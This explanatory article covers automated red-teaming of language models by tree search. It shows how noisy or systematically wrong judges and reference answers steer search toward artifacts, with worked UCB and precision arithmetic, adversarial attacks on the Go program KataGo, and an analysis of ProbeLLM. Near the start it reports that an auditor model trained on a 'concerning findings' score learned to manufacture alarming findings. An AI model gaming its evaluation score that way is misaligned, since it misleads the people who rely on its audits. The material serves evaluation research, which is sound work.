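# How noisy evaluators distort tree search for a language model's own failures

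## How one model searches for another's failures

Automated failure search uses language models to test another language model. One model writes test questions, the model under test answers them, and an evaluator scores the answers. The procedure then writes more questions like those scored as failures. This is fast and needs few people, but its weak point is the scoring. Evaluators make mistakes, and because the search follows high failure scores, it will pursue questions where the evaluator was wrong as readily as questions where the tested model was wrong.

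Rosu and Wang (2026) observe in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that AI developers increasingly rely on automated audits before they release a model. One such system is Petri, an open-source kit of probing tools and starting scenarios for an auditor model. But when Rosu and Wang trained an auditor on a score for how concerning its findings looked, it learned to manufacture alarming findings.

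### Target, searcher and evaluator

Suppose a tester wants to find short questions that a chatbot gets wrong, where each question has one right answer. The chatbot is the target. The searcher is a model, together with the procedure around it, that writes the questions and decides what kind to write next. If the searcher asks "What is 17 × 24?" and the target replies 398, the evaluator compares the reply with the reference answer, 408, and records a failure. A few lines of code could do this for arithmetic. A verifier is an evaluator that estimates or checks correctness, and a judge is a language model that applies a written standard to the answer.

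Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) set out this division of labour in three stages: a "red" model generates test cases, the target responds to each, and a classifier picks out the harmful responses. Earlier work had mostly relied on people to write the tests, spot the failures, or both. Newer systems add a loop in which earlier results shape the next test. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tree search.

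### Why testers search

If the target fails on one question in a million, a tester who asks a thousand random questions has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times daily.

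Asking more random questions to find rare failures takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples, and nearly all of those samples are ordinary answers that reveal little about the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

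Searching does better only if failures cluster, and there is some reason to think they do. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to draw out an unwanted behaviour, and they note that the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probability. If the chatbot's mistakes are concentrated in long multiplications, a searcher that has found two such mistakes can write more long multiplications.

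A tester who steers the search toward failures no longer knows how often they happen in normal use, because a test set full of long multiplications doesn't represent the questions users ask. Liu and colleagues correct for this with probability weights. Their method copies half-finished answers that look likely to turn into failures, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights of those that remain, so that the final estimate of the failure rate stays unbiased however the method sorts the answers. Without such weights, a search produces a list of failures but no estimate of how common they are.

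### The search tree

A tree is a convenient record of what the searcher has tried. Here is a small one for the chatbot:

```
short questions with one right answer
├── long multiplication
│   ├── 317 × 486
│   └── 3,170 × 486
├── unit conversion
│   └── 26 miles in kilometres
└── calendar dates
    └── days from 1 February to 1 March 1904
```

Each entry is a node. The top node is the root, the nodes directly beneath a node are its children, and a node without children is a leaf. Depth counts the steps down from the root, so the questions here are at depth two. The branching factor is the number of children per node. A tree with branching factor b and depth d has b to the power d leaves, so a tree with eight children per node and eight levels has nearly 17 million. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* that a search that can ignore half the options at every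 level cuts its work by a factor of two per level. Over eight levels, this reduces the work by a factor of 256.

The designer chooses what each node represents. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search-based reasoning, distinguishes nodes that hold a partial chain of reasoning, a single step, or a complete solution, with each edge representing a rewrite. In failure search, a node can likewise be a whole question, whose children are variants of it, or the conversation up to some turn. Finer nodes allow more flexible guidance, but they multiply the branches and increase the computation required.

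The evaluator scores the leaves, but to choose between branches such as long multiplication and calendar dates, the searcher needs a score for each branch. The backup rule computes that score from the leaf scores. Suppose three multiplication questions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 for the severity of the mistake. Backing up the mean gives the branch 0.47, and backing up the maximum gives it 0.9. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom tested both rules in a Go program and found that the mean underestimated a position's value while the maximum overestimated it, because with few trials the move that looks best is often just the luckiest.

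### Three ways to spend the budget

The simplest procedure is best-of-N sampling. The searcher writes N questions independently, so the results of one don't influence the others. The evaluator scores all of them, and the tester keeps the one with the highest failure score. This search is a tree one level deep and N wide.

Beam search works level by level. With a beam of three and four variants per survivor, the searcher writes 12 questions, keeps the three with the highest failure scores, writes four variants of each, and repeats. This quickly concentrates effort on the highest-scoring questions, but the search never revisits the ones it drops. Coulom saw this danger in earlier Go programs, which kept only the best-looking moves after each round and could discard a good move because of an inaccurate evaluation. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang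 and colleagues, 2025) groups beam search with other methods that depend heavily on the quality of the score guiding them.

Monte Carlo tree search never closes a branch for good. It came out of computer Go, where the tree has to allow for an opponent's replies. Failure search uses the single-agent form: the target simply answers, and nobody plans against the searcher. Each round has four steps:

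1. Selection: start at the root and move down the tree, choosing one child at each node, until reaching a node with room for another child.
2. Expansion: write a new test beneath that node.
3. Evaluation: put the test to the target and score the answer. (In games this step plays the position out to the end, often with random moves.)
4. Backup: update the counts at every node on the path back to the root.

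The selection step has to weigh a branch that has produced many failures against one that the searcher has hardly tried. The usual rule is an upper confidence bound, or UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári brought to trees from the theory of slot machines with unknown payouts. From a parent node u, the search moves to the child v with the largest value of

UCB(v) = p(v) + c × √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

Here p(v) is the average score under v so far, which in this example is its share of recorded failures. N(u) and N(v) are the numbers of tests run through the parent u and the child v, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the tester sets. The first term is larger for branches with higher average scores, and the second is larger for branches with fewer tests.

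Suppose the searcher has run 20 tests on the chatbot, and c is 1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00.

| Branch | Tests | Recorded failures | p(v) | Second term | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Unit conversion | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Calendar dates | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The search picks calendar dates, even though the branch has produced no failures, because two tests are too few to rule it out. If the model answers the next date question acceptably, the branch's value falls to 1.01, which is still the highest, so the search tests it once more. A second acceptable answer lowers the value to 0.88, and the search returns to long multiplication, at 0.96. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors branches with few tests. With c at 0.2, it would have picked long multiplication immediately, at 0.51, compared with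 0.37 for unit conversion and 0.24 for dates.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that when the rule is used on a tree of fixed depth with a fixed set of moves, the probability of picking the wrong branch at the root goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The scores determine which branch counts as wrong. In failure search the scores come from the evaluator, so more rounds make the search more likely to find the branch with the highest rate of recorded failures, whether or not those failures are real.

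### When the evaluator is wrong

A genuine failure is a result that meets the stated definition of failure when someone checks it carefully. An artifact is a recorded failure that exists only because the evaluator, the reference answer or the test itself is wrong. Imagine 10,000 answers from the chatbot, of which 100 are genuine failures, and a judge that makes some mistakes in both directions:

| | Genuine failure | Acceptable result |
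|---|---|---|
| Judge records a failure | 90 | 495 (artifacts) |
| Judge accepts the answer | 10 | 9,405 |

The true-positive rate is the share of genuine failures that the judge catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of recorded failures that are genuine, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The other 85% or so are artifacts, even though the judge gives the right verdict on 95% of all answers.

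Precision depends on where the tests come from as well as on the judge. If both of the judge's error rates stay the same and the search moves to a branch where 30% of the answers are genuine failures, precision rises to about 89%, which is the reason to search. This calculation no longer holds if the search moves into a region where the judge is unusually inaccurate.

How much a judge's errors distort the search depends on the kind of error. Random error varies from one scoring to the next. Suppose the judge reads a long worked answer and, about one time in ten, at random, picks out an intermediate figure instead of the final one. Averaging reduces this error. Coulom notes, for random games, that the mean of N independent results has 1/N of the variance of a single result. One verdict from this judge has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the mean of nine independent verdicts has a standard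 deviation of 0.1.

Systematic error recurs on the same kind of input. Suppose the judge's reference answers treat 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Asked for the number of days from 1 February to 1 March 1900, the target correctly answers 28, but the reference answer is 29, so the judge records a failure. The judge will record the same failure each time it grades this answer, so averaging its verdicts only makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

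The two kinds of error also affect the search differently. In the earlier example, the calendar branch had two tests and no failures. If the judge wrongly marks the next answer as a failure through a random slip, and every later verdict is right, the branch gets four more tests instead of two before the search leaves it, which is a small waste. But if the searcher has hit on the year 1900 and keeps writing variants, the judge wrongly marks every one as a failure. The branch's recorded failure rate then climbs towards 100%, and the UCB rule sends most of the remaining budget there. The counts look the same as they would if the target had a real weakness.

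### What "its own weaknesses" covers

One model can fill more than one of the roles of target, searcher and evaluator. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) describes a method called Self-Challenge, in which the target is also the searcher. The model answers a set of queries and then, when researchers prompt it, summarises the patterns in its own errors, which people help to evaluate and refine. It is also common for models from the same family to fill different roles. Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the queries in their tests of Claude models for misuse, so the searcher and targets came from one family. In the main experiments on ProbeLLM, GPT-5.2 both wrote the tests and judged the answers, and the targets included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss-20b, so one family appeared in all three roles.

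Using the same model in more than one role avoids building and maintaining a separate evaluator, but it can introduce systematic error. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output when it acts as judge, and could make it worse. A judge with that bias would miss some real failures when scoring its own answers. Shared ignorance has the same effect. If the model that writes the reference answers and the model being tested both treat 1900 as a leap year, both will answer that February 1900 had 29 days, and the judge will mark the answer correct. Unlike artifacts, which appear in the list of recorded failures and can be checked there, mistakes shared by the target and evaluator are never recorded.

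## Deciding what counts as a failure before searching

People can agree on every move of a game and still disagree about whether the loser played badly. This happened with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their first winning strategy relied on a detail of the scoring rules, and many Go players dismissed it as a technicality. Their second won by capturing stones, and people learned to play it themselves.

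### Winning by passing

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them if play continued, and remove them before counting. This step is hard to automate. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer Go, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

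KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search checks what would follow. Users set the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary by having it play that copy repeatedly. KataGo was the target, the adversary and its training were the searcher, and the scoring rules were the evaluator.

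The adversary took a small corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo had surrounded. KataGo was far ahead by human standards, and it passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored points for its corner, which contained no enemy stones, but KataGo got none for its much larger area because the scattered stones were still in it. With its search switched off, KataGo lost 99.9% of games to this strategy. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played Go very badly, and Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beat it by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in another, according to the records in *Human games*.

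Go players objected to the result in *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One called it an artifact of the automatic scoring, because KataGo had correctly treated the scattered stones as dead and had won under the rules people use. Another objection was that KataGo had trained under different rules than the experiment used.

The objection about training was mistaken. KataGo trains on many sets of rules, and its developer told Wang and colleagues that the rules they used accounted for between a few percent and 20% of the training data. Under those rules, weak stones inside an opponent's area are ignored, but only if the surrounding stones are so secure that they couldn't be captured even with unlimited moves in a row. The surrounding stones in the published games weren't that secure. The researchers had also switched off KataGo's optional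 settings that make it pass early, as a polite human player would. When KataGo searched a little, it found that passing would lose and played on. One critic withdrew the claim after looking up the definitions.

The complaint about scoring is harder to answer. Another commenter in the same discussion accepted that the network had a blind spot but saw no reason to fix it, because the network's job is to suggest moves for the search to check and hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search. *Pass attack*, the researchers' own account, puts the limit of the strategy at about eight visits per move. Wang and colleagues found that, at that limit, the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when it used an approximation that needed less compute.

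The disagreement is about what counts as a failure. These games are failures if the term means losing under the rules the program was set up to play, but artifacts if it means playing badly in normal use. Both are sensible things to test for, and more games wouldn't settle which definition the researchers should have used. A tester who writes the definition down first, including the rules and the amount of search, at least knows what a figure like 99.9% refers to.

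### Winning by capture

Wang and colleagues next patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while the outcome was still open. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a quite different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

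| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. So more search helps, but no practical amount removes the weakness.

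The games against the original version were necessary because the patch had created a weakness of its own, and a tester who looked only at the patched program would have reported it as a failure. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched KataGo often couldn't pass, so it had to make the losing move. In one position the original passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version moved and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly, but it lost to the original KataGo.

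People could also reproduce the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost heavily to KataGo in July 2026 despite starting two stones ahead (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), before recovering to win the series 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). In August the former world champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people can now beat the best programs with deliberately foolish-looking play, even when giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

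The new attack captures KataGo's stones, so there is no dispute about whether they are dead. A later commenter in the LessWrong discussion accepted that this answered the complaint about technicalities. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

### Defending against one known attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. Even without search, that network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The problem was close to solved if failure meant losing to that particular adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

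Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, started from a broader definition. They wanted a program that nobody could lead into a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and that no cheaply trained adversary could reliably beat. They tested KataGo's own defence, and then one of their own in which attacker and defender trained in turn for nine rounds. New adversaries beat both:

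| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small interior group | 65,536 | 42% |

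They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because all the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks (*Vision transformer*). The new program also lost to ring attacks. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two types of network and significantly reduced the original adversary's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. That result measures resistance to a known attack, which the two defences in the table also resisted well.

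The gift attack shows why it helps to settle the definition early. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from taking one back. The adversary's win depends on a rule, as it did in the passing trick. But Tseng and colleagues point out that the exchange wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule. It is a blunder under their definition, so there is no need to argue again about technicalities.

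### How ProbeLLM records a failure

Most tests of language models have nothing like a game board that everyone can check to see whether the model failed. ProbeLLM, the tree search by Huang and colleagues, relies on reference answers. It records a failure whenever a judge decides that the target's answer doesn't match the reference, and that yes-or-no verdict guides the whole search.

The search starts from questions in five public test sets: MMLU (academic subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Questions the target gets wrong become the first nodes of two trees. The broad tree, called Macro, extends the search to new topics. It groups the questions tried so far by similarity, gives the question-writing model a typical one from each group, and prompts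 the model for something different. The local tree, called Micro, makes small changes to existing questions, such as swapping a name or attribute.

Each round uses the UCB rule to choose a tree and then a node within it. The question-writing model then produces a new question and a reference answer. It can search the web and run Python code to work out or check that answer. If its code still fails after three retries, ProbeLLM discards the question. Otherwise, the target answers the question, and GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues ran 100 rounds per test set, or 500 per target. With GPT-5.2 writing the questions, the average cost stayed below ten cents per test.

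They kept to questions with well-defined answers because a reference leaves the judge less room for interpretation than an open-ended standard does. But one of their example failures comes from a request to design a database for a public library, a task with many acceptable answers. The analysis of the target's answer contains two complaints. One is that the design stores each author's name in two places, which is a real fault because the question asked for a design without such duplication. The other is that some of its constraints contain subqueries, supposedly against the SQL standard. The standard allows them as an optional feature, though most database systems don't support it. A tester who had decided beforehand whether "correct" meant following the standard or running on a common system would know how to treat that complaint.

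### What the failure rates measure

Across 12 targets, the share of questions that ended in a recorded failure ranged from 31% (GPT-oss-20b on SuperGLUE) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP). In a separate comparison of older and newer models, the rate averaged over four test sets fell from 75% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. Because the search was steered toward failures, these aren't rates of failure in ordinary use.

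Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target. AutoDetect looks for patterns among badly answered questions and writes harder ones on the same themes. PAIR rewrites a single question in response to the judge's score. ProbeLLM recorded failures on 71% to 90% of its questions, depending on the test set, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR. People also rated ProbeLLM's questions as clearer and more often correct, which suggests that worse questions alone don't explain its higher failure rates.

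The comparison is still loose, because the methods searched for different things. PAIR looked for answers that scored below 5 out of 10, AutoDetect looked for answers that scored 1 or 2 out of 5, and ProbeLLM checked whether each answer matched the reference answer. Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only as a point of reference, since PAIR was built to make attacks succeed rather than to map a model's weaknesses.

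Searching deeper raised the recorded failure rate on four of the five test sets. On SuperGLUE the rate dipped slightly at depth four, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the search mostly finding repeats by then. They take the overall result as a sign that depth helps, but they didn't have people check the questions separately at each depth. The rise could mean that deeper questions expose more real mistakes, but it could also mean that more of them have wrong references, because the search builds them from questions the judge has already marked as failures.

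The same doubt applies to the model that writes the questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the search with two other models in that role:

| Target | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Every target has a higher recorded failure rate with Llama's questions, although Llama is the weaker model. Its questions may have happened to be harder, or it may have written more wrong references. The pattern fits the second explanation. A wrong reference adds a failure only when the target would otherwise have got the question right, so wrong references should raise the rates of strong targets most, and the smallest rise is for Ministral, the weakest target. Four targets are too few to settle this, so someone would have to check a sample of references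 from each question writer.

ProbeLLM's "noise rate" is the share of failures that a clustering algorithm, run after the search, can't group with similar ones, so it doesn't measure this problem. For Llama-3.1-8B the rate was 37% with ProbeLLM, 61% with AutoDetect and 77% with PAIR. Huang and colleagues read AutoDetect's high rate as a sign of spurious discoveries, but a real mistake also counts as noise if it is unlike the others. And if a faulty reference treats 1900 as a leap year, fifty artifacts built on it would form a cluster and not count as noise.

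### What people checked

Huang and colleagues had four doctoral students and one undergraduate in computer science check samples of the results. The students found 93.6% of the reference answers correct, 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous. They also judged the targets' answers themselves and agreed with GPT-5.2 every time.

These are good results, but Huang and colleagues don't give the number of questions behind them, and for the perfect agreement that number matters a great deal. If the five people checked 30 verdicts and found no errors, the judge could still be wrong nearly 10% of the time. With 300 verdicts, the limit would be about 1%. (Both figures are upper ends of a 95% confidence range.)

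The agreement also covers only part of the scoring. To check a verdict, people saw the question, the target's answer and the reference, with supporting evidence only where they needed it. So the test measures how well GPT-5.2 compares an answer with a reference. If the reference wrongly lists 29 days for February 1900 and the target answers 28, a person and a judge relying on the reference will both mark the target wrong.

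The 93.6% figure covers wrong references. The people who checked each reference saw the evidence behind it, but some questions were far from their own field. One cluster of GPT-5.2's recorded failures concerned hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. A computer science student can check that a cited page supports the reference, but may not notice that the question leaves out a condition that would change the answer.

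### Why wrong references matter more for strong targets

Suppose 6.4% of the references are wrong and each wrong one produces an artifact. Then 1,000 questions produce 64 artifacts. A target with a recorded failure rate of 75%, like GPT-3.5-turbo, has 750 recorded failures, about 9% of which are artifacts. A target with a rate of 29%, like GPT-5.2, has 290, about 22% of which are artifacts.

The assumption is too harsh in one respect. When the reference is wrong, the target may also be wrong in a different way, and then the recorded failure is genuine. The target with a 29% recorded failure rate fails 226 of the 936 questions with correct references, or about 24%. If it makes mistakes equally often on the other 64 questions, about 15 of its 64 recorded failures there are genuine and 49 are artifacts, or 17% of all 290. For the target at 75%, the same calculation leaves about 17 artifacts,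 or 2% of 750. The correction lowers the artifact count for both targets, but by far more for the weaker one.

As targets improve, genuine failures become rarer, but the wrong reference answers remain. A target that never made a mistake would still have 64 recorded failures in 1,000 questions, all caused by wrong references. So a reference set that is good enough for finding an older model's weaknesses may not be good enough for its successor.

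### When the search prefers the wrong region

The illustration so far assumes that errors are spread evenly over all questions. But when the local tree generates variants of a question whose reference is faulty, as in the leap-year example, the errors are concentrated in one region.

A hypothetical chatbot answers questions from two regions. Region A is long multiplication, where it makes many mistakes and the reference answers are mostly right. Region B is calendar dates, where it makes few mistakes but many reference answers are wrong. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the judge catches every genuine failure.

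| Per 1,000 tests | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine failures | 200 | 50 |
| Acceptable answers | 800 | 950 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 30% |
| Artifacts | 40 | 285 |
| Recorded failures | 240 (24%) | 335 (33.5%) |
| Artifacts among recorded failures | 17% | 85% |

Region A has four times as many genuine failures, but the search uses only the recorded rates, so it favors region B. B's false-positive rate is 30% here, but any rate above 20% would put B ahead.

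In this case the search finds fewer genuine failures than testing without a search. A tester who split 1,000 tests evenly between the regions would find 125, but if the search sends 900 of them to region B, it finds 65. The search appears to do better because it records more failures in total, about 326 instead of 288. The tester might then report that the chatbot gets a third of date questions wrong, when the true figure is one in 20.

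### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues back up the method with mathematical proofs. One concerns the local tree. It assumes that failures cluster, so that close variants of a failed question also fail with at least some probability p. The chance that n independent variants produce at least one more failure is then at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.2 and ten variants, the chance of at least one more failure is about 89%. In the proof, another failure counts as confirmation that the target has a systematic weakness. But if the first failure came from a faulty assumption in the reference, the variants may fail with a probability of 0.9, and just two of them will produce another recorded failure 99% of the time. The formula is correct in both cases, but the search "confirms" the artifact with fewer variants than it needs for the real weakness.

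Their convergence theorem concerns the choice between regions. It uses the idea of regret, which is how many failures the search misses by not always testing the best region. After T tests, the regret is

R(T) = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Here μ* is the failure rate of the best region, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the expected failure rates of the regions the search chose for each test. The theorem is that R(T)/T approaches zero as T grows, so the search eventually runs nearly all its tests in the best region.

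But the search learns these rates only from the judge's verdicts. In the example, μ is therefore 0.24 for region A and 0.335 for region B, and B is the "best" region. The theorem guarantees that a long enough search will settle there. The proof relies on a standard limit on how often a search using the UCB rule picks an inferior option in n tries:

8 × ln(n) / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

Δ is the gap between the two failure rates, here 0.095. In a million tests, region A would get at most about 12,250, or 1.2%. With the 100 tests that Huang and colleagues used, the limit for these two regions is more than 4,000, so it rules nothing out. The gap would have to be larger than about 62 percentage points for the limit to fall below 100. A short search may therefore still spend many tests on region A, though the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

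Huang and colleagues argue that checking references with tools reduces the variance of the estimated failure rates, which helps the search converge. Lower variance helps against random error, but the errors in region B are systematic, so a steadier estimate only gets closer to 33.5%, which is not the genuine failure rate. If μ measured only genuine failures, it would be 0.20 in region A and 0.05 in region B, so every 1,000 tests in B would find 150 fewer genuine failures than 1,000 tests in A. That loss keeps growing as the search runs.

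## Estimating how much of a high score is error

A tester who knows three rates can predict how many recorded failures will be artifacts. Let π be the base rate, the share of all answers that are genuine failures. If the judge catches a share t of those failures and wrongly marks a share f of the acceptable answers, its precision is

π × t / ( π × t + (1 − π) × f )

The judge from the first example, with t at 90% and f at 5%, has a precision of about 15% when 1% of the answers are failures. With rarer failures the same judge does much worse:

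| Base rate | Genuine failures caught, per 100,000 answers | Artifacts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

As the base rate falls, the number of artifacts hardly changes, while the genuine failures nearly disappear. A more sensitive judge wouldn't help much, since catching every failure at a base rate of 1% would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. Reducing false positives would help a lot more. At that base rate, half of the recorded failures are genuine once the false positive rate, f, falls to about 0.9%. To reach the same precision at a base rate of 0.01%, the judge could make only one false positive in about 11,000 acceptable answers.

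### Many chances for a false alarm

A search also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If N answers are all acceptable and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the evaluator's false-positive rate f is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% over 100 answers and 63% over 1,000. If the target fails on one question in a million, 1,000 random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a real failure, so a tester who records one failure should assume it is an artifact until someone has checked it. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 tests to 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 20,000.

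### The optimizer's curse

Something similar happens when the judge scores severity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. If someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will, on average, be lower than that estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

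The overstatement shrinks when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, it is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave an overstatement of 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a mistake in the simulation.

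Picking the highest estimate can still be the right decision even though that estimate is too optimistic, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He discusses decision trees in which one step picks the best option and the next averages over several such picks. Averaging doesn't cancel the bias, because the estimate for every pick is biased upwards. The same applies to a failure search that takes the maximum within each branch and then averages across branches.

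### Splitting a score into severity and error

We can estimate how much of a winning score reflects true severity with a simple model. The model treats each score as the sum of a true severity and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with variances σₛ² and σₑ². Severity and error are each measured from their averages, so a severity of zero means an average answer.

To find the expected severity behind a score y, take the remainder that is left after subtracting b times the score from the severity, and choose b so that this remainder is uncorrelated with the score. The covariance of severity and score is σₛ², because the error is independent of severity, and the variance of the score is σₛ² + σₑ². The covariance of the remainder with the score is therefore

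σₛ² − b × (σₛ² + σₑ²)

This is zero when b = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²). In this model, uncorrelated also means independent, so the score carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero. That leaves

expected severity given score y = y × σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²)

The fraction is the score's reliability. If severity and error vary equally, it is one half, and half of any high score is error.

If severity and error both have a standard deviation of one, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55, of which 1.77 is severity and the rest is error.

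| Results scored | Winning score | True severity | Error | Severity with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, searching more widely always finds worse failures on average, but the overstatement grows at the same rate. A single winner can differ a lot from these averages. If it scores 3.55, its true severity has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.4 and 3.2.

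A noisier judge also produces higher winning scores, so a tester who compared two judges by their highest-scoring finds would choose the worse one. If the error variance is four times the severity variance, the highest of 100 scores averages 5.61, but the actual severity of that find averages only 1.12.

When every score has the same reliability, this adjustment lowers the winning score but doesn't change the ranking. When reliabilities differ, it can change the ranking too. Suppose an answer checked by code scores 3 with a reliability of 0.9, and a long essay read by a judge scores 4 with a reliability of 0.5. The expected severities are 2.7 and 2.0, so the lower-scoring answer is expected to be the worse failure. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gave a similar example with boxes of coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. Nine others held 45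 coins each, but their labels had large random errors. Five of those labels were above 50, and the highest was 60, so choosing the box with the highest label would yield only 45 coins.

### How well the model fits real selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions, and the procedure kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. Hu and Tang picked winners on a small set of questions and then scored them on others. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, its lead over the average rewrite shrank on the new questions to between 1% and 51% of its original size, depending on the model and task.

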